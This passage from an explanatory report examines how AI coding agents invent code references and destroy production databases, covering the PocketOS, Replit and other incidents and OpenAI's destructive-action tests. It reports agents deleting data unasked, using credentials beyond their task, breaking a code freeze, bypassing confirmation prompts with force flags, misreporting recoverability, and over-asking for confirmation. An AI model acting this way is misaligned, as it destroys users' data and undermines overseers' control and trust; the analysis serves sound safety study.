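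Even an accurate check produces many false alarms when invented names are rare. Suppose a check correctly classifies 89% of both real and invented names. GPT-4 Turbo invented 3.59% of its Python package names, or about 36 in 1,000. The check would flag 32 of those, along with 106 of the 964 real names, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be correct.

### Reading the model's internal activity

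In the master's thesis *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) looked for signs of error inside the model. A separate classifier, rather than the model itself, predicts whether the program will pass its tests. It does this by reading a hidden state, the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model.

Klassert collected ten answers per task from four open models: Qwen3-Coder, GPT-OSS-20B, Nemotron 3 Nano and Olmo 3.1 Instruct. The tasks came from LiveCodeBench, which consists of programming-contest problems, and BigCodeBench, which requires calls to popular Python libraries. The classifier, a set of decision trees, took one hidden state from the model's last layer as input. Klassert kept all answers to a given problem together, in either the training data or the test data, so the classifier couldn't score well by memorizing problems.

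On LiveCodeBench, the best AUROC for each model was between 0.85 and 0.90, but it was already between 0.78 and 0.86 at the first token of the answer, before the model had written any code. Much of the signal may therefore reflect how hard the problem is rather than a particular mistake in the program. The highest F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.96. Labeling every program correct would have scored about 0.93, because seven in eight of that model's usable programs were correct.

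On BigCodeBench with short instructions, each model's best AUROC was only 0.64 to 0.73. This weaker result matters more for invented references because BigCodeBench tasks depend on knowing real library functions. A classifier trained on LiveCodeBench and tested on these tasks reached 0.58 to 0.65.

Calibration shows the same contrast. On a separate collection of Qwen3-Coder's answers to LiveCodeBench, the classifier's Brier score was 59% lower than that of a forecast that always gives the average success rate. The best existing method for correcting the model's output probabilities achieved a 47% improvement. On BigCodeBench with short instructions, the classifier's best improvement for each model was only 4% to 11%.

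Klassert also tried to locate the errors. In programs already known to be faulty, the three lines with the highest risk scores included a faulty one 81% of the time for Qwen3-Coder and 71% for GPT-OSS-20B. Three lines chosen at random would have included one 59% and 38% of the time, respectively. The labels for faulty lines are approximate, because Klassert had another model repair each program and treated the lines it changed as faulty.

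Hidden states could also reduce the compute needed to estimate semantic entropy. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) trains classifiers to predict the entropy from a single hidden state, which can come from before the model starts writing. A classifier that predicts entropy accurately would still miss errors that the model repeats in every sample.

Klassert judged programs by their test results or output, as did Bouchard and colleagues. By that standard, a valid DELETE that removes the right rows from the wrong database could count as correct. A high score from any of these methods would not show where the command will run.

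### What an agent's explanation is worth

After an accident, people often ask the agent what happened, as PocketOS's founder did. The reply is newly generated text, but engineers can use the session's record to check some of its claims, such as which command ran and whether the agent looked up the server's address first.

A statement such as "I assumed this was staging" is harder to confirm because it concerns the cause of the command. The record contains the assumption only if the agent wrote it down before acting. Otherwise, the model may offer this explanation because it is a common reason for such accidents or because the user's question suggested it. In the snowballing experiments by Zhang, Press and colleagues, models readily produced false explanations that fit a wrong answer already in the text.

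A model could in principle explain accurately why it issued a command. When it processes the record again, it can recompute much of the internal activity that led to the command, and its reply could draw on that. But models don't reliably put such information into words, as the tests of GPT-4o's stated confidence and of Gemma's response to unfamiliar names showed. Those tests covered only whether a model had the right answer or knew a name, which researchers could check, so they give no error rate for the explanations a model gives after an accident.

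The software can also draw an unlikely command by chance. If it draws a deletion to which the model gave a probability of 3%, the record normally includes the command but not the probability. If asked why it deleted something, the agent will probably give a reason, even though the same input would usually have led to a different command.

Notes that the agent wrote before the command are better evidence because they were part of the input that produced it. Engineers can test the notes' influence by restoring the session to the moment before the deletion and sampling the next command many times, without running any of the samples. If the deletion appears in 40 of 100 samples when the notes include "this is the staging database" and in 5 of 100 without that line, the line made the deletion more likely. The agent's later explanation can suggest which lines to test.

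## How agents come to run destructive database commands

In most of the accidents that developers have described in detail, a coding agent was doing an ordinary job, such as reworking a web page or fixing a login, and deleted the database while trying to get past an obstacle. Five steps lead from the obstacle to the loss. Suppose an online shop's developer asks an agent to add phone numbers to the customer records:

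1. An obstacle: the change fails because the structure of the database no longer matches the description in the project's files.
2. A guess: the agent treats the database as a development copy that holds only sample data.
3. A valid command: the agent empties the database and rebuilds it from the project's files, which clears the error.
4. Permission: the server accepts the command because the password in the project's settings belongs to an administrator.
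5. No check: nobody has to confirm the command, and it takes effect at once.

If the guess is right, the repair works and the developer has the new field within a minute, but if the database is the live one, the shop has lost its customer records. An agent can also guess at the cause of an obstacle, as when it takes an empty search result for a sign of a broken database, or at what a fix will affect, as when it expects a deletion to affect only staging.

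### Commands that depend on where they run

Small differences in the text of a command can have large effects:

```
DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 42;
DELETE FROM customers;
DROP TABLE customers;
```

The WHERE clause limits the deletion to one customer. Without it, DELETE removes every row in the table, and DROP TABLE removes the table as well. All three lines are valid SQL, and each is sometimes the right command, for example when a developer wants to delete sample data. In PostgreSQL's default mode, the change takes effect as soon as the command finishes. Users can cancel it only if they opened a transaction first, which holds changes back until they confirm them.

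Developers usually change a database's structure with a migration tool, which runs files of SQL commands, called migrations, in order so that every copy of the database ends up with the same tables. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, traces most data loss by agents to a few commands that change a database's structure. The article, published on the blog of Prisma, which makes a migration tool, promotes a new version of that tool but also discusses the old one frankly.

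Madden calls `prisma migrate reset` historically the worst offender. It deletes everything in the database and then recreates the tables from the migrations. This is a quick way for developers to start afresh on their own copy, but in production it leaves the tables without their customer data. The tool reports success in both cases.

The command contains no address. Prisma reads the address from the project's settings, often from a file named `.env` with a line such as this:

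```
DATABASE_URL="postgresql://admin:PASSWORD@db.example.com:5432/shop"
```

A developer might put the production database's address in a project's configuration file to investigate a bug and forget to change it back. From then on, the usual reset command deletes the production database. Even an agent that has read the file may miss the danger, because an address like `db.example.com` doesn't show whether the server is the production one.

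Madden warns of a similar danger in `prisma db push` and `drizzle-kit push --force`. These commands change the database to match the structure described in the code and delete any data that no longer fits. If an agent renames the field `phone` to `phone_number` in the code, the command may delete the old column, with all the numbers in it, and add an empty new one.

### Why a reset can be the likely next step

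Public writing about databases probably affects what an agent does after an error. Tutorials and forum answers about migrations mostly concern development copies, where a reset is harmless. The writers have little reason to mention that the database is disposable, because their readers know it. A model trained on such text could learn to reset the database after a failed migration without learning that this is safe only when the database is disposable.

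This is only an inference from how models learn. To test it, researchers would have to count what follows migration errors in the training data, or compare models trained with and without such text.

There is better evidence that tools themselves prompted resets. According to Madden, older versions of Prisma suggested a reset whenever the database got into a state they could not handle. People followed this advice and lost their data, and agents later did the same. An agent receives the suggestion in its input just before it produces the next command, so it can run a reset without having learned the habit from tutorials. Prisma stopped offering resets in version 6.5.

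Safety prompts can have the same effect. Many tools ask a person at the keyboard to confirm a dangerous command. When a program runs the tool and nobody can answer, the tool stops with an error, and the error often includes the way around it. Madden quotes this one:

```
Use --force to run this command without user interaction.
```

Another message names the flag `--accept-data-loss`. PostgreSQL gives similar hints. If an `orders` table refers to `customers`, PostgreSQL rejects a TRUNCATE command that would empty only `customers`, but the error message mentions `TRUNCATE ... CASCADE`, which empties `orders` too. These hints help an administrator who knows what is in the tables. For an agent, they are the most recent text about the error, and they contain a flag or command that will get past it.

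Madden argues that agents bypass warnings because their goal is an exit code of zero, which signals that a program succeeded. This fits the way developers reward models for passing tests, though Madden offers cases and no measurements. In one case, a user reported to Anthropic that its agent Claude Code had dropped 87 tables after being asked to change a single field. The `.env` file pointed to the production database, and no part of the tool checked for this. The agent didn't invent any names, but its commands relied on a false assumption about the database it was connected to.

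### A comparison that emptied a live database

A command can also destroy data without containing a word like "reset" or "drop". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates one such accident to July 28, 2026, when a developer was using Claude Opus 5 on a personal web project. According to Antipov's summary of the developer's Reddit post, the agent was reworking the site's comparison pages. The developer had connected it directly to the live database, hosted by Supabase, and had allowed it to run commands and fix problems with the database's structure.

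The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. To find out what structure the project's migrations would produce, Prisma runs them on a spare database, known as the shadow database. It wipes the shadow database at the start of every run, without asking, because nothing of value should be in it. Prisma usually creates this database itself. Many hosting companies don't allow that, so the user has to provide an address, and here the agent provided the address of the live database:

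```
prisma migrate diff ... --shadow-database-url "<live database>"
```

Prisma reset all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from an outdated folder of migrations. The site lost its users, reviews and ratings, along with almost 130 entries about tools. The two tables for blog posts and API keys disappeared entirely because the old migrations did not include them.

According to Antipov's headline, the agent mistook the production environment for a test one. The published details also fit a mistake about the command. The agent may have correctly identified the address as the live one but assumed that a command named "diff" would only read from it. Prisma's documentation warns against using the main database as the shadow database, but a model can miss that warning as easily as a person can. Knowing which mistake occurred would help, because looking up the server's name would have prevented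 only the first.

A few minutes after running the command, the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage. It then told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. This prompt, accurate disclosure let the developer start the repair at once. Backups and other sources supplied most of the lost content.

Nearly everything known about this accident comes from the developer's post. The developer wrote that weaker models had never wiped the same project's database, but we can't conclude from one accident that Opus 5 is more dangerous. The weaker models may never have run a command that needed a shadow database.

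Similar reports exist for other companies' models. In *Critical Bug Report*, a post on a Google developer forum, a user describes using Google's coding tool Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro to fix an administrator's access to a small app. The tool failed to connect to the database. The user stopped the command and then found that all the data was gone. When asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had tried to reset the administrator's password and had accidentally deleted all the tables. Resetting a password does not normally require touching any table except the one that stores it. The post doesn't include the command the agent ran, so it is impossible to say whether the agent misjudged the database, misjudged the command or gave a false report of what it did.

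### The PocketOS deletion

The most closely documented case involves PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* dates the deletion of its database to April 24, 2026. PocketOS was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and had chosen Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. The cloud provider Railway hosted the database.

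The founder, Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the following day, before anyone knew whether the data could be recovered. Crane writes that the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch, where a password or key did not match the system it was for. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files. Crane stresses that nobody had asked it to delete anything.

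To delete the volume, the agent needed an API token, a kind of password for programs. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent used it to send Railway one request, with this instruction:

```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

In GraphQL, the language of Railway's API, a mutation is any request that changes something. The instruction identifies the volume by a string of letters and digits, so it doesn't include the word "staging" or "production". Railway deleted the volume, which contained the production database, without asking for confirmation, and the whole operation took nine seconds.

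Railway's backups of the volume disappeared from view along with it. Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and complains that the warning was hard to find. His most recent other copy of the data was three months old. By Saturday morning, customers were arriving for cars and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane restored the old copy and spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

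#### Which failures occurred

The error appears to have been a false assumption about what the deletion would affect, not an invented reference, since the token, the API function and the volume were all real. In the reply that Crane published, the agent wrote that it had guessed at the effect and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume's ID, but such a reply is weak evidence of what led to the command.

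Neither Crane nor Railway explains how an agent working in staging got the ID of a production volume. The agent may have taken the wrong ID from a list and been mistaken about which disk it was deleting. Staging and production may also have shared a volume, in which case the agent was mistaken about what else depended on it.

The agent also failed to follow rules in its instructions. According to Crane, both Cursor's standard instructions and PocketOS's own rules for the project should have prevented the deletion. One rule in the agent's reply forbids destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user requests them. Git manages versions of code, and a request to Railway's API is not a git command, so the agent violated the purpose of this rule but not its wording. The reply also includes a rule against guessing, which is difficult for a model to obey because it has no reliable signal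 of when it is guessing.

#### What the agent had been told to do

Accounts of the original task differ. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) describes it as a "routine infrastructure optimisation" and says that the agent misinterpreted a command to "clean up unused resources". The article presents Crane's post as its source, but the post mentions no such command. This matters because a command to clean up would have given the agent permission to delete something, and its only mistake would have been what it deleted. By Crane's account, the agent decided to delete something without being asked.

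Railway's statement, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, supports Crane's claim that the deletion was the agent's own idea, but Railway could see only the request that reached its servers and would have needed Crane to tell it about the task. None of the accounts includes the full session log. The claim therefore rests on Crane, who had more reason than anyone to examine the log but also had an interest in the answer.

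#### What the token allowed

Crane claims that Railway's tokens cannot be limited and that each one has full control of the account. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers several levels of access and that PocketOS's token happened to have the broadest, though he concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Besides a separate system for third-party apps, he lists three levels:

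| Type of token | Reach | Could it delete the production volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything in the user's account | Yes. PocketOS had this type |
| Workspace | One workspace, such as a team's | Yes, if production is in that workspace |
| Project | One project, down to a single environment | Only if the token covers production |

The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, an article from a site that collects stories of software failures, tried out Railway's token page and found each side partly right. Tokens do have different levels of access, but even the narrowest allows any action within its environment. Someone who wants a program to manage web domains in production must give it a token that can also delete production volumes. A token restricted to staging would have stopped the agent, but it couldn't have been used to manage the live service's domains.

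#### How the data came back

On April 27, Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was recovered, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data again, while Tom's Hardware says only that the restoration was "apparently in full". Crane confirmed the recovery, but the claim that it was complete comes from Railway. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) still lists significant data loss in a summary marked as AI-generated, perhaps because it draws on Crane's first post.

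The source of the recovered data is less clear. Crane had written that Railway stores backups on the same volume as the data, so one deletion destroys both. The Daily WTF doubts this is literally true and suspects Railway merely deleted the backups whenever a customer deleted the volume. Abdelwahab says the request also triggered the backups' deletion, which made them look unavailable in Railway's dashboard. He adds that Railway keeps separate disaster backups for all customers at another location, but doesn't say outright that the recovered data came from them.

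Either way, a usable copy existed throughout the crisis. Crane did not know about it, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Meanwhile, he put a three-month-old database into service. It had no accounts for customers who had signed up in those three months, but the payment company kept billing them.

### Replit and the code freeze

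In an earlier case, an agent disobeyed a rule that clearly covered its command. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was testing Replit, a platform whose agent builds and runs applications. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" to prevent changes to the production system. He had also told the agent not to proceed without human approval.

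The obstacle seems to have been database queries that returned no results. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had run unauthorized commands and panicked at the empty results. The report doesn't establish what the agent took those results to mean. The agent may have made a false assumption about the state of the database, but the evidence indicates only that it broke a rule it knew.

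Because the agent could still change the database, the freeze must have existed mainly as an instruction. An instruction makes a model less likely to run certain commands, but it doesn't block them as a database account without permission to delete would block a deletion. Crane makes the same point about Cursor's rules, which he calls "advisory, not enforcing". He also cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. By Crane's account, a member of Cursor's team attributed this to a bug in a mode that should have limited the agent to reading and planning, so the case may be better evidence about the software around the model than about the model itself.

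Replit's agent also misreported whether the data could be recovered. Lemkin said he recovered it after the agent told him that the platform's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work. The agent's apparent admission that it "destroyed months of work in seconds" also overstated the loss if the data was recoverable.

Such an error can make a recoverable loss permanent, because a user who believes that nothing can be restored may rebuild the database and overwrite what remained, or miss the provider's deadline for undoing a deletion. A model can easily make this mistake because whether a rollback is possible depends on how the provider stores its data, which the agent may be unable to see. The agent's statement was a guess about the provider's system, just as its earlier commands may have been guesses about the database. A model that runs a destructive command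 will not necessarily misreport it, since the Opus 5 agent reported its deletion accurately.

### Whether the model or the access is at fault

Everyone who has written at length about these accidents spreads the blame, but they do so differently. Crane blames the PocketOS deletion on Cursor, Railway and backup design, and leaves the model's responsibility for another article. Madden regards such accidents as failures of tools, not agents. The Daily WTF says the case was "also a PocketOS failure". By then, Crane had contacted lawyers, Railway had customers to reassure, and Prisma had a new version to promote. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time the data was restored.

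There is a strong case that the companies' access rules and backups were at fault. PocketOS kept a powerful token in a plain file where any program or new employee could have found it, and relied on one provider for both its database and its recent backups. The Daily WTF points out that Crane had a copy from three months earlier, so the company must once have made backups outside Railway's system and then stopped. Antipov makes a similar argument about the Opus 5 accident, in which the developer gave an agent unrestricted access to a live database without requiring approval. On this view, an agent will sooner or later run any command available to it, and the owner has to plan for that.

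Crane thinks Railway should have demanded confirmation, for instance by making the user type the volume's name. The Daily WTF replies that few cloud providers do this in their APIs. By convention, a valid token shows that its owner wants the action carried out. This worked fairly well when people wrote the programs and knew in advance which requests they would send. With an agent, the owner may learn of the request only after it has succeeded. Abdelwahab accepts part of Crane's criticism. The API deleted volumes immediately, while the dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action, and Railway has since added the delay to the API.

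But wide access explains only why the deletion succeeded, not why the agent tried to delete a volume when a password did not match, or why it searched unrelated files for a token that would let it. An engineer who finds a key in a colleague's file would normally ask what it is for before using it. Abdelwahab observes that a person running a command knows the reason for it, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of the task, which can drift. Crane adds that PocketOS had paid for the most capable model and given it explicit safety rules, so its customers could hardly have expected it to choose a model more carefully.

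People also make these mistakes, as the history of Prisma's reset command shows. This weakens the claim that the failure is peculiar to language models, but it doesn't excuse a model's mistakes. The available accounts describe only accidents, not the much larger number of sessions that ended well, so they can't show whether agents make the mistake more often than people with the same access.

The accounts do not establish whether PocketOS had let its Cursor agent run command-line programs without approval, and Cursor's share of the blame depends on this. The Daily WTF notes that Cursor requires human approval for actions through third-party connectors unless the user has exempted them, and suggests that PocketOS had switched this protection off. But the agent did not use Railway's connector. Crane and Abdelwahab both reproduce a request sent with `curl`, a command-line program for contacting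 web addresses. Cursor's documentation, as quoted by Crane, says that its guardrails can stop command-line actions that might destroy a production environment. Cursor's protection therefore failed unless PocketOS had allowed the agent to run such commands without approval, in which case PocketOS had removed the last check itself.

All five steps were necessary, so looking for a single cause is misleading. The model's guess determines whether a destructive request gets sent, and the access rights and backups determine how much damage it does. With Railway's new 48-hour delay, the same guess would probably have led to a short outage and an embarrassing message to customers. If the model had stopped to ask about the mismatched credential, even the overpowered token would have done no harm that day.

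A company deciding what to fix does better to start with access, because it can change a token's permissions in an afternoon but cannot retrain the model. Those permissions are irrelevant to judging the model, though. If Railway had rejected the request, Crane would have had no reason to write about the incident, but the agent's assumption would have been just as false.

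## Testing and training models to avoid destructive actions

Accident reports show how an agent can end up deleting a database, but not how often this happens or whether newer models do it less. Measuring this requires tests with a known number of attempts. OpenAI has published scores from one such test since November 2025 and trains its coding models on similar situations.

### Why incident counts give no rate

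Public reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate because they give neither the total number of failures nor the total number of sessions. Most accidents probably stay private, since a company has little reason to announce that it lost customer data, and a developer who restores a test table from a backup has little to report. Dramatic accidents get more attention, such as a startup losing its database in nine seconds. Nobody outside the companies that run the agents can count the sessions.

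Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. The count alone doesn't give a rate, which would be about one in 53,000 sessions if the cases came from ten million sessions and one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion. If only one accident in 100 became public, both rates would be 100 times as high. The cases are still useful as examples of what can go wrong, though Cyera sells software for securing data and AI systems and benefits when such accidents look common.

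Counts of reported deletions are also a poor way to compare models. In July 2026, *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026) collected reports from three developers that GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, had deleted their files or a production database. A new flagship attracts many users at once, so a burst of reports may reflect its popularity as much as its behavior. According to the article, every reported deletion happened in a mode that gave the agent full access to the machine. Restricting access probably does prevent deletions, but the same pattern would appear if most people who give agents large jobs choose full access.

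### What OpenAI tests

A system card is a report on a model's abilities and risks that its developer publishes with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) introduced a test of destructive actions for the models behind Codex, the company's coding agent. Harmless-sounding requests such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch", it warns, can lead an agent to use commands like these:

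- `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything in it without asking.
- `git clean -xfd` deletes every file that Git does not track, including those that the project tells Git to ignore. The `.env` file with the database's address is often one of them.
- `git reset --hard` throws away edits that nobody has yet saved to Git's history.
- `git push --force` replaces the history on a shared server with the agent's version, which can remove colleagues' work.

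In the test, an agent does an ordinary programming task in a project that also contains a user's changes. The agent fails if it destroys those changes. OpenAI's descriptions don't include the number of tasks or the exact grading rules, but a score of 0.75 probably means that the agent avoided destructive actions in 75% of runs.

OpenAI repeated the test for later models in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026):

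| Model | Score | Date of the card with this score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | November 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | November 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | November 2025 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | December 2025 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | March 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | March 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5, later figure | 0.88 | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | July 2026 |
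| GPT-5.6 Terra (cheaper) | 0.81 | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (cheapest) | 0.73 | July 2026 |

The scores rose until GPT-5.5 and then fell for all three GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI describes Sol as still strong and only slightly below GPT-5.5. The five-point gap could easily be due to chance if there were 100 tasks, but that would be unlikely with 1,000, so it is hard to tell whether the gap is real without knowing the number of tasks.

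Differences in prompts make these scores harder to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) mentions new instructions in Codex's command-line tool that tell the model to settle conflicting edits with the user before it continues. The largest jump in the table, from 0.76 to 0.88, came with that model. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI says it tested earlier models with extra cautionary prompts and trained GPT-5.6 to do without them. The added prompt may therefore explain some of the jump, and removing it may explain some of the later fall. OpenAI doesn't say whether the July figure for GPT-5.5 includes the prompt.

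An agent could also get a perfect score by doing nothing. The GPT-5.6 card addresses this with a combined measure, which counts a run only if the agent completed the task correctly and overwrote nothing it should have kept. On this measure GPT-5.5 and Sol both scored 0.44, Terra 0.37 and Luna 0.32. If both measures cover the same runs, Sol's results break down as follows:

- In 44% of runs, it completed the task and left the user's data intact.
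- In 39%, it left the data intact but did not complete the task correctly.
- In 17%, it overwrote data.

Sol therefore failed at its task in nearly half of its safe runs, and GPT-5.5 failed in exactly half. An agent that gives up early may never reach the point where it could have overwritten anything, so some of these runs are weak evidence that the model avoids destructive actions.

### Training with a simulated user

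OpenAI found that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits that a user had made during the session. To train against this, OpenAI used a "user model", a stand-in for the developer, that made conflicting edits while the agent worked. During reinforcement learning, the agent earned a reward if it did not revert them. A training task of this kind might go as follows:

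1. The agent has to add a discount to an online shop's checkout. It edits the file `checkout.py`.
2. Meanwhile, the simulated user changes the tax rate in the same file from 19% to 20%.
3. The agent runs the project's tests, and one fails because it still expects the old tax rate.
4. The agent inspects the file and finds a line, `TAX_RATE = 0.20`, that it did not write.
5. It could run `git restore checkout.py`, which brings back the last saved version, and then add the discount again. The test would pass, but the user's edit would be gone. Or it could leave the line alone and tell the user that the test is out of date.
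6. The training software checks whether the new tax rate is still in the file. If so, the agent earns the reward, and training makes the choices that led there more likely.

If developers reward a model only for passing tests, erasing the user's line doesn't lower its reward, and in this example even raises it. The new reward favors keeping the line, but it can't be the only reward, because an agent that never opened the file would earn it every time.

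OpenAI created the test to check that this training works, but the published scores don't isolate its effect. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the first model whose card describes the training, scored 0.05 higher than GPT-5.1-Codex, which had scored 0.04 higher than GPT-5-Codex. Because successive models differ in many ways, OpenAI would have to compare two copies of one model, one trained with the simulated user and one without, to measure the training's effect.

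The training also covers only part of the problem. An agent can see a conflicting edit by reading the project's files, but those files may not show which database the agent is about to reset. However, a model might learn a broader rule from the training, such as leaving alone whatever it did not create. The agent at PocketOS deleted a volume it had not created, so that rule would have stopped it.

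### Undoing only the agent's own changes

Results from a harder test suggest that training to avoid destructive actions does not easily carry over to more difficult tasks. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5.4 system card that destructive actions can be especially common when the task involves deletion, such as undoing changes or cleaning up, in a project where users or other agents are also working. The agent then has to keep track of which changes are its own, sometimes over a very long session.

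OpenAI tested this on difficult long sessions and reported how often the agent reverted its work perfectly and how often the user's work survived. The figures for GPT-5.5 come from OpenAI's card of April 2026:

| Model | Perfect reversion | User's work preserved | Score on the main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
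| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.90 |

GPT-5.3-Codex did much better than GPT-5.2-Codex on the main test, which measured whether a model left a user's edits alone during ordinary work. It did worse on this test, where it had to tell the user's edits from its own when undoing changes. Whatever improved its result on the main test, whether training or prompting, did not help it here.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on this kind of task, in which they had to revert their own changes and protect the simulated user's work. The training did not reward deleting everything or doing nothing. Both models did far better, but GPT-5.5 still failed to preserve the user's work in 43% of these difficult cases. The GPT-5.6 card's section on destructive actions does not include this test.

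### Replaying real sessions

Developers can only write tests for situations they have thought of. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also replayed internal coding sessions, cutting each one off at some point and having both GPT-5.5 and Sol continue from there. A developer could similarly estimate the chance of a deletion by sampling an agent's next command without running it.

Another model simulated the results of the new commands, since actually running them could have caused damage. The simulation drew on the state of the project's code at that moment, a collection of earlier commands and their outputs, and the original session. A monitoring model then rated the agent's behavior from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval. Level 4 requires a broader misaligned plan, and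 OpenAI has not observed Sol carrying one out.

Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw a rise of similar size when it monitored its staff's use of Sol, though it describes the absolute rates as low. Level 3 also includes actions that delete nothing, such as disabling a monitoring system, so the rise is not a direct measure of lost data. But it is consistent with the lower score on the main test, and it comes from real tasks people had given an agent.

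OpenAI attributes such behavior to eagerness to finish and a tendency to treat anything as allowed unless someone has clearly forbidden it. It suspects that part of the increase comes from Sol's greater persistence at its highest reasoning settings, and it found that prompts stressing persistence can make the problem worse. Persistence also makes an agent useful on long tasks, which is one reason this behavior is hard to train away.

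In one session, this led to a false assumption. A user had authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. Sol could not find them where it looked, so it chose three other machines without asking, stopped programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be lost. Sol needed to compare its targets with the user's list.

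In another session, a job could not read its cloud files. Sol searched hidden stores of credentials on the local machine and copied an access token to the machine running the job, although the user had only asked it to keep the work going. The PocketOS accident began in a similar way.

Sol's written reasoning describes planned deletions more explicitly than GPT-5.5's does, so a monitoring model that read only the reasoning detected destructive behavior more easily. OpenAI cautions that this doesn't necessarily mean Sol deletes more.

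OpenAI reports in its September 2026 safety overview that GPT-6 Astra, Sol's successor, was significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data, in realistic browsing and office settings. Those settings differ from the coding tests, so this claim can't be used to add Astra to the table of scores above.

Anthropic also tests for destructive actions by starting from real sessions with its coding agent, a method called "destructiveness resampling" in *Claude Code*, a page of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic calls an action reckless if it ignores a commonsense or explicitly stated safety limit, according to the related page *Reckless Agentic Behavior*. Anthropic reports that the later model Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals.

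### From test scores to accidents

The test places every run in a dangerous situation, but most real sessions never enter one, so a score of 0.88 does not mean that an agent destroys something in 12% of its sessions. As with the reset after a failed migration, the overall rate also depends on how often such situations arise.

Suppose a conflict like those in the test arises in one session in 1,000. A failure rate of 12% would then mean one accident in about 8,300 sessions, or 1,200 in ten million. Sol's failure rate of 17% would mean 1,700. The drop from 0.88 to 0.83 therefore means over 40% more accidents if the situation arises equally often. A more persistent agent may also get into such situations more often, because it works longer and tries more ways around an obstacle.

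The failure rate in ordinary conflicts could be much lower than in the test, because OpenAI deliberately places the user's changes where the model is likely to overwrite them. The score is little evidence of whether the rate would be higher or lower in other situations, such as a failed migration.

A model may also detect that it is in a test. It might then take more care than usual and score too high, or infer that nothing real is at stake, delete freely and score too low. The second possibility matters here because the same assumption leads agents to wipe live databases.

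Replayed sessions are more realistic but still imperfect. When OpenAI showed Sol a real session next to a simulated continuation and asked which was real, Sol chose the simulated one 42% of the time. If the two had been indistinguishable, the figure would have been about 50%. But an agent in the simulation has a harder task, because it sees no real session to compare with its own.

Training can also make an agent too cautious. Developers often need to delete things, and an agent that refuses to empty a staging table has failed to do what they asked. OpenAI lists unnecessary requests for confirmation among the deceptive behaviors it measures in the GPT-5.4 card, and one test in the GPT-5.6 card covers agents that avoid a clear task by asking for permission.

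Explicit rules can help a model decide when to ask for confirmation. OpenAI trains its models to follow a confirmation policy that developers can adjust, and Sol scored between 0.93 and 0.99 on tests of whether it followed the policy while operating a computer. The published scores cover financial transactions, high-stakes communication and general confirmations, with no separate score for deletions. A rule such as "ask before deleting production data" works only if the agent correctly identifies production data.

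Pairs of tasks could test whether an agent finds out which database it is connected to before deleting data. Both tasks would contain the same request to delete sample customers from staging, the same project files and the same table, but the open connection would lead to staging in one and to production in the other. The agent could look up the server's address in either task. It would pass only if it deleted the customers from staging and stopped before deleting any from production. An agent that always deleted or always refused would fail every pair.

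## Reducing invented code

Invented names are easier to prevent than destructive actions because software can look up whether a package or function exists. Developers can give the model facts before it writes, restrict what it writes, check the finished code, or retrain the model.

### Adding documents to the prompt

Retrieval searches a collection of documents for text related to a request and adds the best matches to the prompt. It is especially useful for private projects, whose code a model can't have learned in training.

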